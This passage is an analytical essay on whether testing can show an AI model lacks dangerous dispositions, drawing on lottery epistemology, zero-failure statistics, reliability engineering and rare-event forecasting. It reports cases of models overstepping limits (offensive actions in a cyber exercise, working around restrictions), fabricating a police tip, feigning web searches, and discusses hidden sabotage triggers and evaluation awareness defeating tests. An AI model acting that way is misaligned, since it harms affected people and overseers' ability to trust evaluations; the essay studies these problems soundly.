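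A score that averages over test situations depends on which situations the testers happened to include. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, try to measure the underlying tendency instead. Suppose someone offers a model $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance is worth the most on average, $15, so a model does badly if it is too cautious or too reckless. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give each model a position θ on a scale of, for example, risk aversion, and give each task a lower limit l and an upper limit u. The probability of success is

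P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

where σ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, a sets how sharply success falls off at the limits, and A scales the peak to 1. If θ is well below l or well above u, one of the σ terms is close to zero and the model will probably fail. The researchers find the θ that best fits a model's successes and failures. They pushed six families of models towards one end or the other of four such scales, and the positions they estimated from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the approach to more traits.

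This is evidence that tests can measure something about a model that lasts beyond the test. But the method assumes that a single position describes the model across situations. A model with a hidden trigger has no such position, and if the trigger never comes up in testing, its estimated θ will match a harmless model's.

Many tests of propensities also rely on asking the model what it would do. One tells the model that it is a babysitter and asks it to choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call such tests questionnaire-style assessments and argue that the answers reveal little about AI agents, which are language models connected to software that feeds them information, gives them tools and carries out their commands.

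A questionnaire gives a model a short paragraph that points out the moral issue and a list of answers to pick from, while an agent takes in a long stream of messages and files and can type commands. The agent also acts over many steps and reacts to the results, and its software may prompt it to plan and to store what it has done. For example, a questionnaire might tell a model that the company will replace it tomorrow and ask whether it will secretly copy itself. A real agent would have to infer that it will be replaced from an email about a new version, mixed in with lunch plans and a fire safety policy.

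They cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in conversation but carried out the same requests when they ran as agents. In another experiment, standard training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. They admit that this evidence is preliminary and that the question is still open. Even so, the burden of proof seems to be on those who rely on questionnaires. A model that is asked about a situation is not in that situation, so on Manley and Wasserman's account its answers don't count towards the proportion that matters, though they could still be evidence about it. Psychologists who measure extraversion with questionnaires need to show that the answers match how people behave, and nobody has shown this for AI agents in general.

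### Three claims about safety

People who call a model safe may mean any of these:

1. The model's next output will be harmless.
2. In a stated use, such as writing code for one company, the model causes harm less often than some figure, say once in 100,000 tasks.
3. The model has no disposition to cause a given harm, such as sabotaging code.

Having a dangerous disposition is different from giving a harmful next output or exceeding the stated failure rate. A model with the disposition will often give a harmless next output. It can also stay below the stated failure rate because the company's work never includes the trigger or because a filter masks the disposition. A model without the disposition can still break a program by mistake.

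The claim that a model's next output will be harmless is a lottery proposition if the only support for it is a low failure rate. Suppose an evaluator knows that a model produces something harmful in one task out of a million, at random. She can be almost certain that the next task will go well, but her only reason is the odds, and the same reason applies to the task that will go wrong. The claim would still be a lottery proposition if the rate were one in a billion. For it not to be one, she needs a different kind of reason to expect a harmless output, such as knowing that nothing in the next task could trigger harmful behaviour.

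The claim about the failure rate is different because it is about the odds themselves. Even if a ticket holder does not know that she lost, she knows that her chance of winning was one in a million, because she knows how many tickets there are. The evaluator, however, has to estimate the failure rate from a sample of tests, and a much worse model could have passed the same tests by luck. Statisticians can bound the probability of such luck but not eliminate it, so one could argue that "my sample is not one of the misleading ones" is also a lottery proposition. But people ordinarily think they know things from samples, for example that most adults are shorter than seven feet. If that is knowledge, some claims about failure rates can be too.

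Whether the claim that a model has no dangerous disposition is a lottery proposition depends on what supports it.

### A lottery of models

Suppose a saboteur has tampered with exactly one of 1,000 AI models so that it will sabotage code under a condition only the saboteur knows. The models look identical from the outside, and all have passed the same tests. An evaluator picks model 1 and believes it is harmless. Her belief has a 99.9% probability of being true, and if it is true, she also has a very good reason for it.

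Parity reasoning applies here as it does to lottery tickets. The evaluator's grounds are the same for every model, so if they could give her knowledge about each harmless one, she could work out, without examining any of them, which model the saboteur tampered with. Hill and Schechter would reject that last step, as they do with tickets. But anyone who denies that the ticket holder knows she lost should also deny that the evaluator knows model 1 is harmless.

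Suppose a new test exposes the tampered model half the time. If the evaluator runs it only on model 1, and model 1 passes, the chance that it is the tampered one falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,999. After ten passes, if the results are independent, the chance is about one in a million. But if she gives all 1,000 models the same ten tests and they all pass, the chance for model 1 is 1 in 1,000 again, even though its own results are the same. She knows that the tampered model passed by luck, and she has no reason to think model 1 is less likely to be that model than any other.

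Suppose a developer has trained a single model and tested it thoroughly. She knows of no tampering and does not know that any model like hers is dangerous. Vogel's parked cars were troublesome because some cars on streets like yours are certain to be stolen. The developer's case lacks that feature. If her model passed thousands of tests and then sabotaged a program, that might be abnormal as well as unlikely.

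Even with only one model, she could be in the same position as a lottery ticket holder. Training starts from random settings, and she could divide the possibilities by which settings the computer picked. If she knew that one setting in 1,000 produces a dangerous model, her position would match the ticket holder's, as in DeRose's billionaire's draw, where the possibilities are numbers instead of tickets. She is not in that position because she has no such figure.

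It would be odd if an evaluator knew that her model was harmless only because she lacked a figure for how often such models are dangerous. Suppose she put the chance that her model was dangerous at 1 in 100, and then learned that for models trained in this way it is 1 in 1,000. This is good news, but it puts her in the position of someone with a lottery ticket, who seems not to know that it will lose. If she knew before that her model was harmless, she would seem to have lost that knowledge by learning that the risk was lower. The best response is that lacking the figure removes one argument against her knowing, but gives her no reason to think that she knows. For that she needs evidence that links her test results to what this model would do outside the tests.

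### Finding a fault and finding none

Testing can show that a model has a dangerous disposition much more easily than it can show that the model has none. An evaluator needs only one good example to show that some condition triggers sabotage, but to show that no condition does, she would have to rule out every one, and she can test only some of them. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) notes that a model's outputs under the tested conditions do not uniquely identify the dispositions that produced them. For example, a model would have a perfect record even if it behaved well only on the exact inputs in the test set.

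However many tests a model passes, the results don't entail that it has no dangerous disposition. They could still give us knowledge that it has none. A score printed in a newspaper doesn't entail that the Bulls won, but almost everyone thinks a reader can know from it that they did.

Developers already treat good and bad test results differently. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025), which reports tests of one of the company's smaller AI models, describes scenarios that tempt a model to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Haiku 4.5 behaved almost perfectly, but it often remarked that it might be in a test. This is a sign of evaluation awareness, which means that a model recognises it is being tested. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results as an assurance of safety, but said that poor results would have been concerning.

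The same difference matters when a developer decides whether to release a model. If the model repeatedly deceives its users in tests of whether it behaves as the developer intends, those results could be reason enough not to release it. But good results on the same tests would not show what the model might do in situations the tests did not cover.

One harmful act shows that a model can do something, but may not show that it tends to. Repeating the situation helps show whether it does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked a model called Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left its internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, or about a fifth, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real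 people and organisations. Behaviour that frequent is hard to dismiss as a slip.

While assessing other cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic edited the record of one to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, and the model still took offensive actions. The behaviour therefore did not depend on one exact set of details. Anthropic still thought it unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. The failure rate in ordinary use could be low even if the model has the disposition. The institute also ran its tests without the safeguards that Anthropic puts around the models it releases generally, so it was testing the model without protections that might keep the disposition from showing.

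### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene. It had seen nobody, and the website gave no description. The site recorded the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. The police learned of it when Anthropic told them in October.

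Nine months before the tip, the system card had reported Anthropic's "strongest safety performance to date". That claim was based on 830 transcripts in which another model put Haiku 4.5 through a wide range of scenarios and looked for problems such as deceiving users and taking drastic action without being asked. About 9% of the transcripts showed clear signs of evaluation awareness, which Anthropic said reduced its trust in the results. The false tip is consistent with the card, because a model can do better than earlier models and still have a harmful tendency. But it counts against concluding from the card that Haiku 4.5 would not invent evidence for the police.

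There is a fair case that the tip was a single error. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the model's instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. On a page with a tip form, sending a tip is an obvious example task, and a model with nothing to report would have to make something up. Nothing suggests that Haiku 4.5 was trying to mislead the police, so the tip does not seem to reflect the kind of goal-directed disposition that Silva, in *Legal Standards of Proof*, thinks can support a case against a person in court.

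But there was at least one other incident like the tip. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four categories of unintended action by its models. In another case, a Claude model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in the report as "persistence", in which a model that cannot complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. That description does not fit the tip very well, since the model's instructions had not ruled out the tip.

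One false tip is very weak evidence that Haiku 4.5 tends to give false information to the police. It is better evidence of a narrower tendency to fill in real forms with invented content when told to carry out example tasks on web pages. The task was routine and involved no unusual prompt or attacker, so a narrow disposition seems more likely than a freak error, but a single run cannot show how strong it is. Anthropic could find out by giving the model the same task many times on copies of pages with similar forms. If the model invented a witness in a fifth of the runs, it would clearly have the disposition. If it never did so again in 1,000 runs, the tip would look more like a rare chance event, though the model might still do the same on a form that nobody had thought to copy.

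## What a clean run shows in numbers

Claude Haiku 4.5 could invent no witness in 1,000 runs on copied forms and still have a failure rate above zero on those forms. A model that invents a witness once in 1,000 runs on average has about a 37% chance of inventing none in 1,000 runs. But a clean series would be strong evidence against a rate of one in 100, because a model with that rate would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of producing such a series.

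### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, so that the result of one makes no difference to the chances in the next. The probability that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find an upper bound on p, statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

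Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, an evaluator can be 95% confident after 3,000 clean tests that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. This means a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance if the rate were any higher. The probability that the rate is below one in 1,000 is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how likely high rates were before the tests.

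*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons and credits it to *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*, a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a certain complication can say only that its rate is probably below 10%. The rule can also be too pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that this pessimism compounds when people combine several bounds. If a model passes 3,000 tests for each of ten kinds of harm, adding the ten bounds gives a total risk of one in 100, but it is very unlikely that all ten rates are as high as their bounds allow.

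Even a very low failure rate produces many failures if enough people use the model. A model that fails once in a million uses will fail about 1,000 times in a billion. An evaluator would need three million clean tests to support the claim that the rate is below one in a million, and three billion to support the claim that a billion uses will produce fewer than one failure on average. Dorman and Gillman (2026) conclude in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent once the public uses a model.

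### The next million uses

A developer may want to know how likely the model is to get through its next million uses without failing. The rule of three can't answer this, because it gives only a bound on the rate. The developer also needs a prior, which is a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates before any testing. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Averaged over all those rates, the chance of passing n tests is 1/(n + 1). The chance that a model which has passed n tests will also pass the next N is therefore

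(n + 1)/(n + N + 1)

After 10,000 clean tests, the model has a 99.99% chance of working without failure on its next use, but only about a 50% chance over its next 10,000 uses and about a 1% chance over its next million.

Statisticians often represent ignorance with the Jeffreys prior instead of the uniform prior. It gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1. With the Jeffreys prior, the chance of a clean million is about 10%, ten times as high as with the uniform prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting conclusions in cases like this, and recommends using whatever real information is available.

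Neither prior gives any probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. After enough clean tests, someone who starts with either prior can become almost certain that the rate is tiny, but they will never come to believe that it is zero.

### Three rivals

Suppose instead that an evaluator starts with a 50% probability that her model has no dangerous disposition. She gives the other 50% to a rival hypothesis about what a dangerous model would be like. Her model then passes 10,000 tests. Assume that a model without the disposition always passes, and let L be the probability that a model fitting the rival hypothesis would have passed them all. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, the probability that her model has no disposition is now

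0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × L) = 1/(1 + L)

The result depends entirely on the rival.

| What a dangerous model would do | Chance it passes 10,000 tests | Probability of no disposition after the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Fail at a fixed rate, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 | 1 in 10,001 | 99.99% |
| Fail once in a million tests | 99.0% | 50.25% |
| Pass every test and fail only elsewhere | 100% | 50% |

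The figure of 99.99% depends on the assumption that a dangerous model would probably fail often. If its failure rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, there is a 99% chance that the model fails more than one test in 100, and 10,000 tests would almost certainly expose it. But people who worry about sabotage mostly worry about a model that sabotages code very rarely, or only when a file contains a string that the tests leave out.

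If a model with the disposition fails one test in a million, the evaluator would need about three million clean tests to reach 95%, and 4.6 million to reach 99%. These numbers depend on the detection rate, the probability that a test exposes a model that has the disposition. If the rate is zero, because the tests never include the trigger or because the model recognises that it is being tested, more tests of the same kind can't help rule out the disposition.

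The forecast also depends heavily on the starting probabilities. With a uniform prior, 10,000 clean tests gave a 1% chance that the next million uses would be clean. If the evaluator instead starts by giving half her probability to "this model never fails" and spreads the rest uniformly, the same tests give a chance of more than 99.99%. The increase comes entirely from her prior. The clean run rules out nearly all the high failure rates, and she had already decided that a rate of zero was far more likely than a rate just above it.

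Even if 99.99% is the right figure, it doesn't settle whether she knows that the model is safe. A ticket in a lottery with 10,000 tickets is also 99.99% likely to lose.

### What the arithmetic assumes

These calculations assume that the tests are independent, that the evaluator draws test situations from the same distribution as real ones, and that the model doesn't change.

Test results are often less independent than their number suggests. Ted Sanders of OpenAI gives an example in a comment that *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025) reprints. A test might have 150 questions on three topics, with ten answers to each question from one trained model. If all 1,500 answers were harmless, the rule of three would give an upper bound of one in 500 on the failure rate. But if failure depends mostly on the question, the evaluator learns little more from ten answers to a question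 than from one, and the bound is closer to one in 50. If her claim is about the training method rather than this one model, she has a sample of one.

Test situations also differ from real ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to use tests in one environment to predict reliability in another. AI models can be sensitive even to wording. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had another model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the model under test. Rewording one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%,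 so a clean run on the original wording would have been almost no evidence that the model would handle the new wording safely.

The model may change too. Developers revise its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user's message, and they retrain it when they find a fault. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that running the repaired program for a long time without failure seems to be the only way to become confident that it hasn't. Strictly speaking, the count of clean tests goes back to zero after each change. Evaluators can reasonably carry over some confidence after a small change, but they can't use the rule of three to calculate how much.

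### A billion hours without failure

Engineers faced the same arithmetic decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear reactors. A common requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

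They asked what a tester could conclude after running a program for t<sub>0</sub> hours without failure. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability of a further t hours without failure is

t<sub>0</sub>/(t + t<sub>0</sub>)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that the program will run for another 1,000 without one. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the tester would first need to watch the program run for a billion hours without failing, which would take about 114,000 years. Someone who wants the same odds for a million hours but can test for only 1,000 must essentially believe the program is that reliable before testing starts.

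Finding and fixing faults does not avoid the problem, because testers tend to first find the faults that cause errors most often. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA. They calculated that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission would take, on average, more than 1.1 million years to fail once in testing, or 114 years if engineers tested 10,000 copies together. They allowed an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 16 days. But flight control software receives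 ten or more inputs a second, so the exception didn't help with aircraft.

AI models are closer to the exception, because a company can run thousands of copies at once and test more conversations in a day than one user will have in a lifetime. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and observed that faster computers had made very extensive testing feasible, but that doubts about the testing equipment then mattered more. In particular, testers must trust whatever decides whether each output is correct, which for AI models is often another AI model. If that model misses half of all harmful outputs, 3,000 apparently clean tests support a bound of only one in 500.

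### The probability of perfection

Littlewood and Strigini also distinguished evidence that a program rarely fails from evidence that it never will. Careful design and proofs of correctness aim to remove every fault, which would make the failure rate zero. They give little indication of how high the rate is if faults remain. They are therefore evidence about the probability that the program has no faults, which engineers call the probability of perfection. The evaluator who started with a 50% probability of no disposition relied on a figure of this kind.

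Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, define a perfect system as one that will never suffer a critical failure, however long people use it. Their work grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two reactor shutdown systems. The main one had about 100,000 lines of software, too many and too complex for anyone to plausibly claim it had no faults. The backup was much simpler and did not depend on software, so engineers might have been able to argue that its design was perfect.

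If both systems are imperfect, nobody can simply multiply their failure rates, because a situation that defeats one is more likely to defeat the other. Littlewood and Rushby get round this by assuming the worst: if the backup is imperfect, it fails every time the main system does. A shutdown then fails only if the main system fails and the backup is imperfect. Whether the backup is perfect doesn't vary from one emergency to the next, so here one can multiply:

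probability of failure ≤ p<sub>A</sub> × p<sub>B</sub>

where p<sub>A</sub> is the probability that the main system fails when needed and p<sub>B</sub> is the probability that the backup is imperfect. If p<sub>A</sub> is one in 10,000, which they considered about the limit of what realistic testing could establish, and p<sub>B</sub> is one in 100, the bound is one in a million. Assessors must add something for mistakes common to both systems, such as a misunderstanding of what counts as dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby suggest one in 100,000, which is ten times the bound itself.

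This approach does little to show that an AI model has no dangerous disposition. If 100,000 lines of ordinary software were too complex for a claim of perfection, it is hard to see what could justify one for a large language model, whose behaviour nobody wrote line by line. The approach is more promising for the safeguards around a model. A company could add a very simple program that blocks every attempt to send money, and collect evidence that this program is perfect. The program would only mask the model's disposition, and only for the harm it blocks. A language model couldn't serve as this kind of filter, because nobody could plausibly claim that it was perfect.

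### Forecasting rare behaviour

AI researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each test than whether the model passed. An engineer can get some idea of how often a river will overflow, even before it floods, from the highest water levels so far. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) apply the mathematics behind such estimates, called extreme value theory, to AI models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

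They start from each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that it produces a certain harmful behaviour. This can be above zero even if the model has refused every time so far. The forecast then works as follows:

1. Collect a sample of queries, say 1,000, and estimate each one's elicitation probability p.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of how rare a score that high is.
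4. Extend the line to estimate the highest score in a much larger set, say 100,000 queries, and convert it back into a probability.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They usually measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, because that took little compute. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability in sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so a minority must have been very far off. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method, and underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a developer feel safe.

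The method did better on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast probability was off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 when no instructions in the smaller sample had made the model more likely than not to pick the harmful answer. But these tests were questionnaires, which have the weaknesses that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe.

Jones and colleagues never forecast for a set more than 1,000 times as large as the sample, and they drew both from the same source. They hope the line continues to billions of queries but haven't checked. The method also needs some warning sign in the sample, and a model with a hidden trigger may show none.

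Later work has made elicitation probabilities easier to estimate. Angell and colleagues asked five models 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable answer to each, 1.6% of the questions produced something harmful. When it answered each question 10,000 times, 74% of them produced something harmful at least once. To avoid so much sampling, they alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect its answers, and weight each by how much less likely the original model was to give it. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples but requires access to the model's internals. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers another way to estimate these probabilities, and its estimates could also be used in Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

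In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance of a rare event using only a model's answers. They break the event into a series of less rare steps, such as an answer that is long, then very long, then extremely long. If each of six steps has a 10% chance given the one before, the event has a one-in-a-million chance, but a researcher can estimate each step from a modest sample. The method generates artificial prompts, and the estimates vary substantially with how it generates them, so they caution against reading the results as failure rates in real use.

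### Simulating a release

OpenAI has tried to make its test situations more like real ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take real conversations between users and an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies that show each kind is the forecast. After release, the researchers measure the same shares in real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

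The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.75 on average. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts had the direction of change right 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The largest error was for cases where a model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real system, which they think engineers can reduce.

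The study also found that rates of misbehaviour shifted while a single model was in use. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one release than it changed from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain part of this variation. This makes it harder to assume that the model and its uses stay the same.

Before the release of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of conversations, and their later audit found none. The rule of three gives the same bound for 100,000 clean conversations, which would still allow 30,000 cases in a billion conversations. They acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million. It would have about a 10% chance of including one. They suggest sampling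 more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. But they accept that this would not be enough if the danger came from a new ability that the old conversations gave the model too little reason to use.

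## Sensitivity: whether the tests would have caught the fault

A simulation that would probably miss a catastrophic failure gives us little reason to think there won't be one. Some philosophers find the same weakness in the belief that a lottery ticket has lost. If the ticket had won, its holder would still believe it had lost, because the odds would have been the same. These philosophers conclude that knowledge must meet the sensitivity condition: if the proposition were false, you would not believe it by the same method.

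Philosophers usually work out what would have happened if a proposition were false by considering possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. They look at the closest worlds where the proposition is false, meaning those that differ least from the actual world. In the closest worlds where your ticket won, a few balls fell differently in the draw, and you still conclude from the odds that you lost. But if you had looked up the winning number in a newspaper, the newspaper in those worlds would have printed your number, and you would not think you had lost.

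Sensitivity could explain why the people Turri and Friedman surveyed were much more willing to say that a ticket holder knew she had lost when she had seen the news, even at the same risk of error. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) give this explanation in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*. They allow for newspaper errors by requiring only that she would "most probably" not have believed that she lost if she had won. They claim that a sensitive belief is better than an insensitive one, other things being equal, but not that knowledge requires sensitivity.

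Robert Nozick, who made the condition famous in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), saw that it has to mention the method used to form the belief. In his example, a grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her he was fine, so she would have believed he was well anyway. She still knows that he is well, because looking at him would not have led her to believe it if he had been ill.

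We can build the method into the condition in two ways. Let P be the proposition and M the method that led you to believe it.

1. Simple version: in the closest worlds where P is false, you do not believe P by M.
2. Nozick's version: in the closest worlds where P is false and you use M to decide whether P is true, you do not believe P by M.

Both explain why the ticket holder doesn't know that she lost. In the closest worlds where she won, she still believes that she lost, because she still relies on the odds.

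### Kattie and Cindy

Zhao (2026) argues in *Solving the Lottery Problem* that neither version gives the right answer in every case. Kattie buys a lottery ticket from a vending machine that hands over the prize money along with any winning ticket. People with losing tickets have to wait for the announcement, and no player knows the machine works this way. Kattie's ticket is a loser. She believes this because of the odds, and she seems to know it no better than any other ticket holder. But if she had won, she would have been holding the money and would not have thought she had lost, so her belief meets the simple version of the condition.

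Nozick's version handles Kattie's case because it applies only to worlds in which she wins and still relies on the odds, as she might if the machine were broken and the money didn't come out. In those worlds she still believes that she lost, so her actual belief is insensitive.

Suppose Cindy has one ticket in a fair lottery with 100,000 tickets and believes that she is unlikely to win. Surely she knows this, but Nozick's version of the sensitivity condition implies that she doesn't. In the closest worlds where her belief is false and she still relies on the same odds, someone might have secretly rigged the lottery in her favour, and she would still think she was unlikely to win. Her method is one-sided, since reasoning from evidence that favours a conclusion can only ever lead to that conclusion.

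One reply is that only true propositions count as evidence. In the rigged lottery it is false that Cindy's chance is 1 in 100,000, so she would lack her actual evidence and could not use the same method. Zhao answers with a case in which Cindy miscounts 1,000 tickets as 999 and concludes that any ticket she bought would have a 1 in 999 chance of winning. She still knows that she would be unlikely to win, but her evidence can't be that the chance is 1 in 999, because that is false. At best, her evidence is that the chance seems to her to be 1 in 999, which could also be true in a rigged lottery.

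The sensitivity theorist can also describe the method more broadly, as using statistical evidence of any kind. The closest worlds where Cindy is likely to win might then be those in which she bought a large share of the tickets, and she would have seen from her statistics that she was likely to win. Zhao objects that this description is too broad. Another player might know nothing about the odds but hastily conclude from a few past losses that she is unlikely to win this time. On the broad description she uses the same method as Cindy, so her belief is also sensitive, but it is not knowledge.

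A defender could try a description in between, such as "working out the chances from the number of tickets". If buying more tickets is a smaller change to the world than rigging the lottery, this description seems to give the right results for Cindy, the careless player and the original ticket holder. But the main reason for choosing it is that it gives those results. Alfano argues in *Sensitivity theory and the individuation of belief-formation methods* that such complications are a fatal defect in the theory. They at least show that we can't say whether a belief is sensitive until we have described the method, and that we can often get the answer we want by changing the description.

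### The rubbish chute

The best-known objection to the condition comes from the philosopher Ernest Sosa. He drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his apartment building and believes that it will soon be in the basement. He seems to know this. If the bag did not arrive, it would presumably be because it had snagged on the way down, which almost never happens. He would still have believed that it would soon be there, so his belief is insensitive.

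Vogel argues that the problem affects inductive knowledge, which goes beyond what a person's evidence entails. In one of his examples, sixty golfers are about to play a short but difficult hole. You know that they will not all get a hole-in-one. If they were all going to, you would still believe that they weren't, because your evidence is about how golfers have played before. When we use observed cases to infer something about an unobserved one, our evidence would often be the same even if the unobserved case were different. So if knowledge required sensitivity, much of what we seem to know by induction would not be knowledge.

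Kelly Becker, who defends a sensitivity theory, accepts this result and says that in such cases we know only that the conclusion is very probable. On that view, Sosa knows that his bag will very probably reach the basement, and an evaluator might know that her model is very probably safe. Kevin Wallbridge denies that the belief about the bag is insensitive. He argues that because snags are so rare, when we imagine that the bag is not in the basement, we should suppose that something earlier was different. Perhaps Sosa never dropped the bag, in which case he wouldn't believe that it was there.

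Some inductive inferences can be sensitive, unlike the one about the rubbish chute. Suppose a company tests 100 identical copies of an AI model and infers that the next copy has no tendency to sabotage code. If the next copy had that tendency, the other 100 would have had it too, because they are the same model, whereas a snag in the chute affects only one bag. The inference could therefore be sensitive if the tests are good. So the sensitivity condition allows some inductive knowledge, but it counts some inferences as knowledge and others as ignorance when they seem equally well supported.

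The rubbish chute example seems to be a good reason to reject sensitivity as a requirement for all knowledge, but it doesn't count against the weaker claim that Enoch and colleagues make. Sosa would be in a better position if a light came on whenever a bag got stuck, even if he already knows where his bag is going.

### Courts, incentives and developers

In 1941 a bus forced Betty Smith to swerve into a parked car in Winthrop, Massachusetts. She couldn't say whose bus it was, but only one company had a route along the street. As Gardiner recounts in *Legal Evidence and Knowledge*, the state's highest court held that this evidence was not enough, even if the mathematical chances favoured her claim.

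Enoch and colleagues compare two simplified cases. In one, an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time says that the bus that caused an accident belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts will accept the witness's word but typically won't find against the company on its market share alone. The sensitivity condition explains the difference. If another company's bus had caused the accident, the witness would probably not have named Blue Bus, but Blue Bus would still have owned 70% of the buses.

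Enoch and colleagues don't think courts should care about sensitivity for the sake of knowledge. They ask you to choose a legal system for your children to live under. In one, courts convict only when they know the defendant is guilty, while in the other they sometimes convict without knowing this but convict fewer innocent people. Enoch and colleagues think choosing the first system would be a kind of fetishism.

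They care about sensitivity because it affects how people behave. They adapt an argument by the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico about evidence of bad character. When someone is deciding whether to commit a crime, his past is already fixed, so the more a court relies on it, the less his chance of punishment depends on what he does now. Statistics have the same effect. If a court would convict Joe because 99 of the 100 people at the concert didn't pay, he gains nothing by buying a ticket. The law deters him only if he will escape punishment by paying. After the concert, this condition becomes that the court would not have convicted him if he had paid, which is what the verdict needs to be sensitive.

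Much of this applies to AI developers. Suppose a regulator approves every model from an established developer because 99 in 100 such models are harmless. An established developer then gets approval whether or not it spends money finding and removing faults. If approval instead depends on tests that a dangerous model would fail, the developer has a reason to make its model safe.

An important weakness in the parallel is that developers often write their own tests, run them, and retrain a model until it passes, whereas a defendant doesn't usually choose the witness against him. This rewards developers for passing, which may be easier than making the model safe. A model trained on the test questions might have passed even if it were dangerous. For the incentive to work, the regulator would need tests that are hard to pass unless the model is safe, and might have to keep some of them secret.

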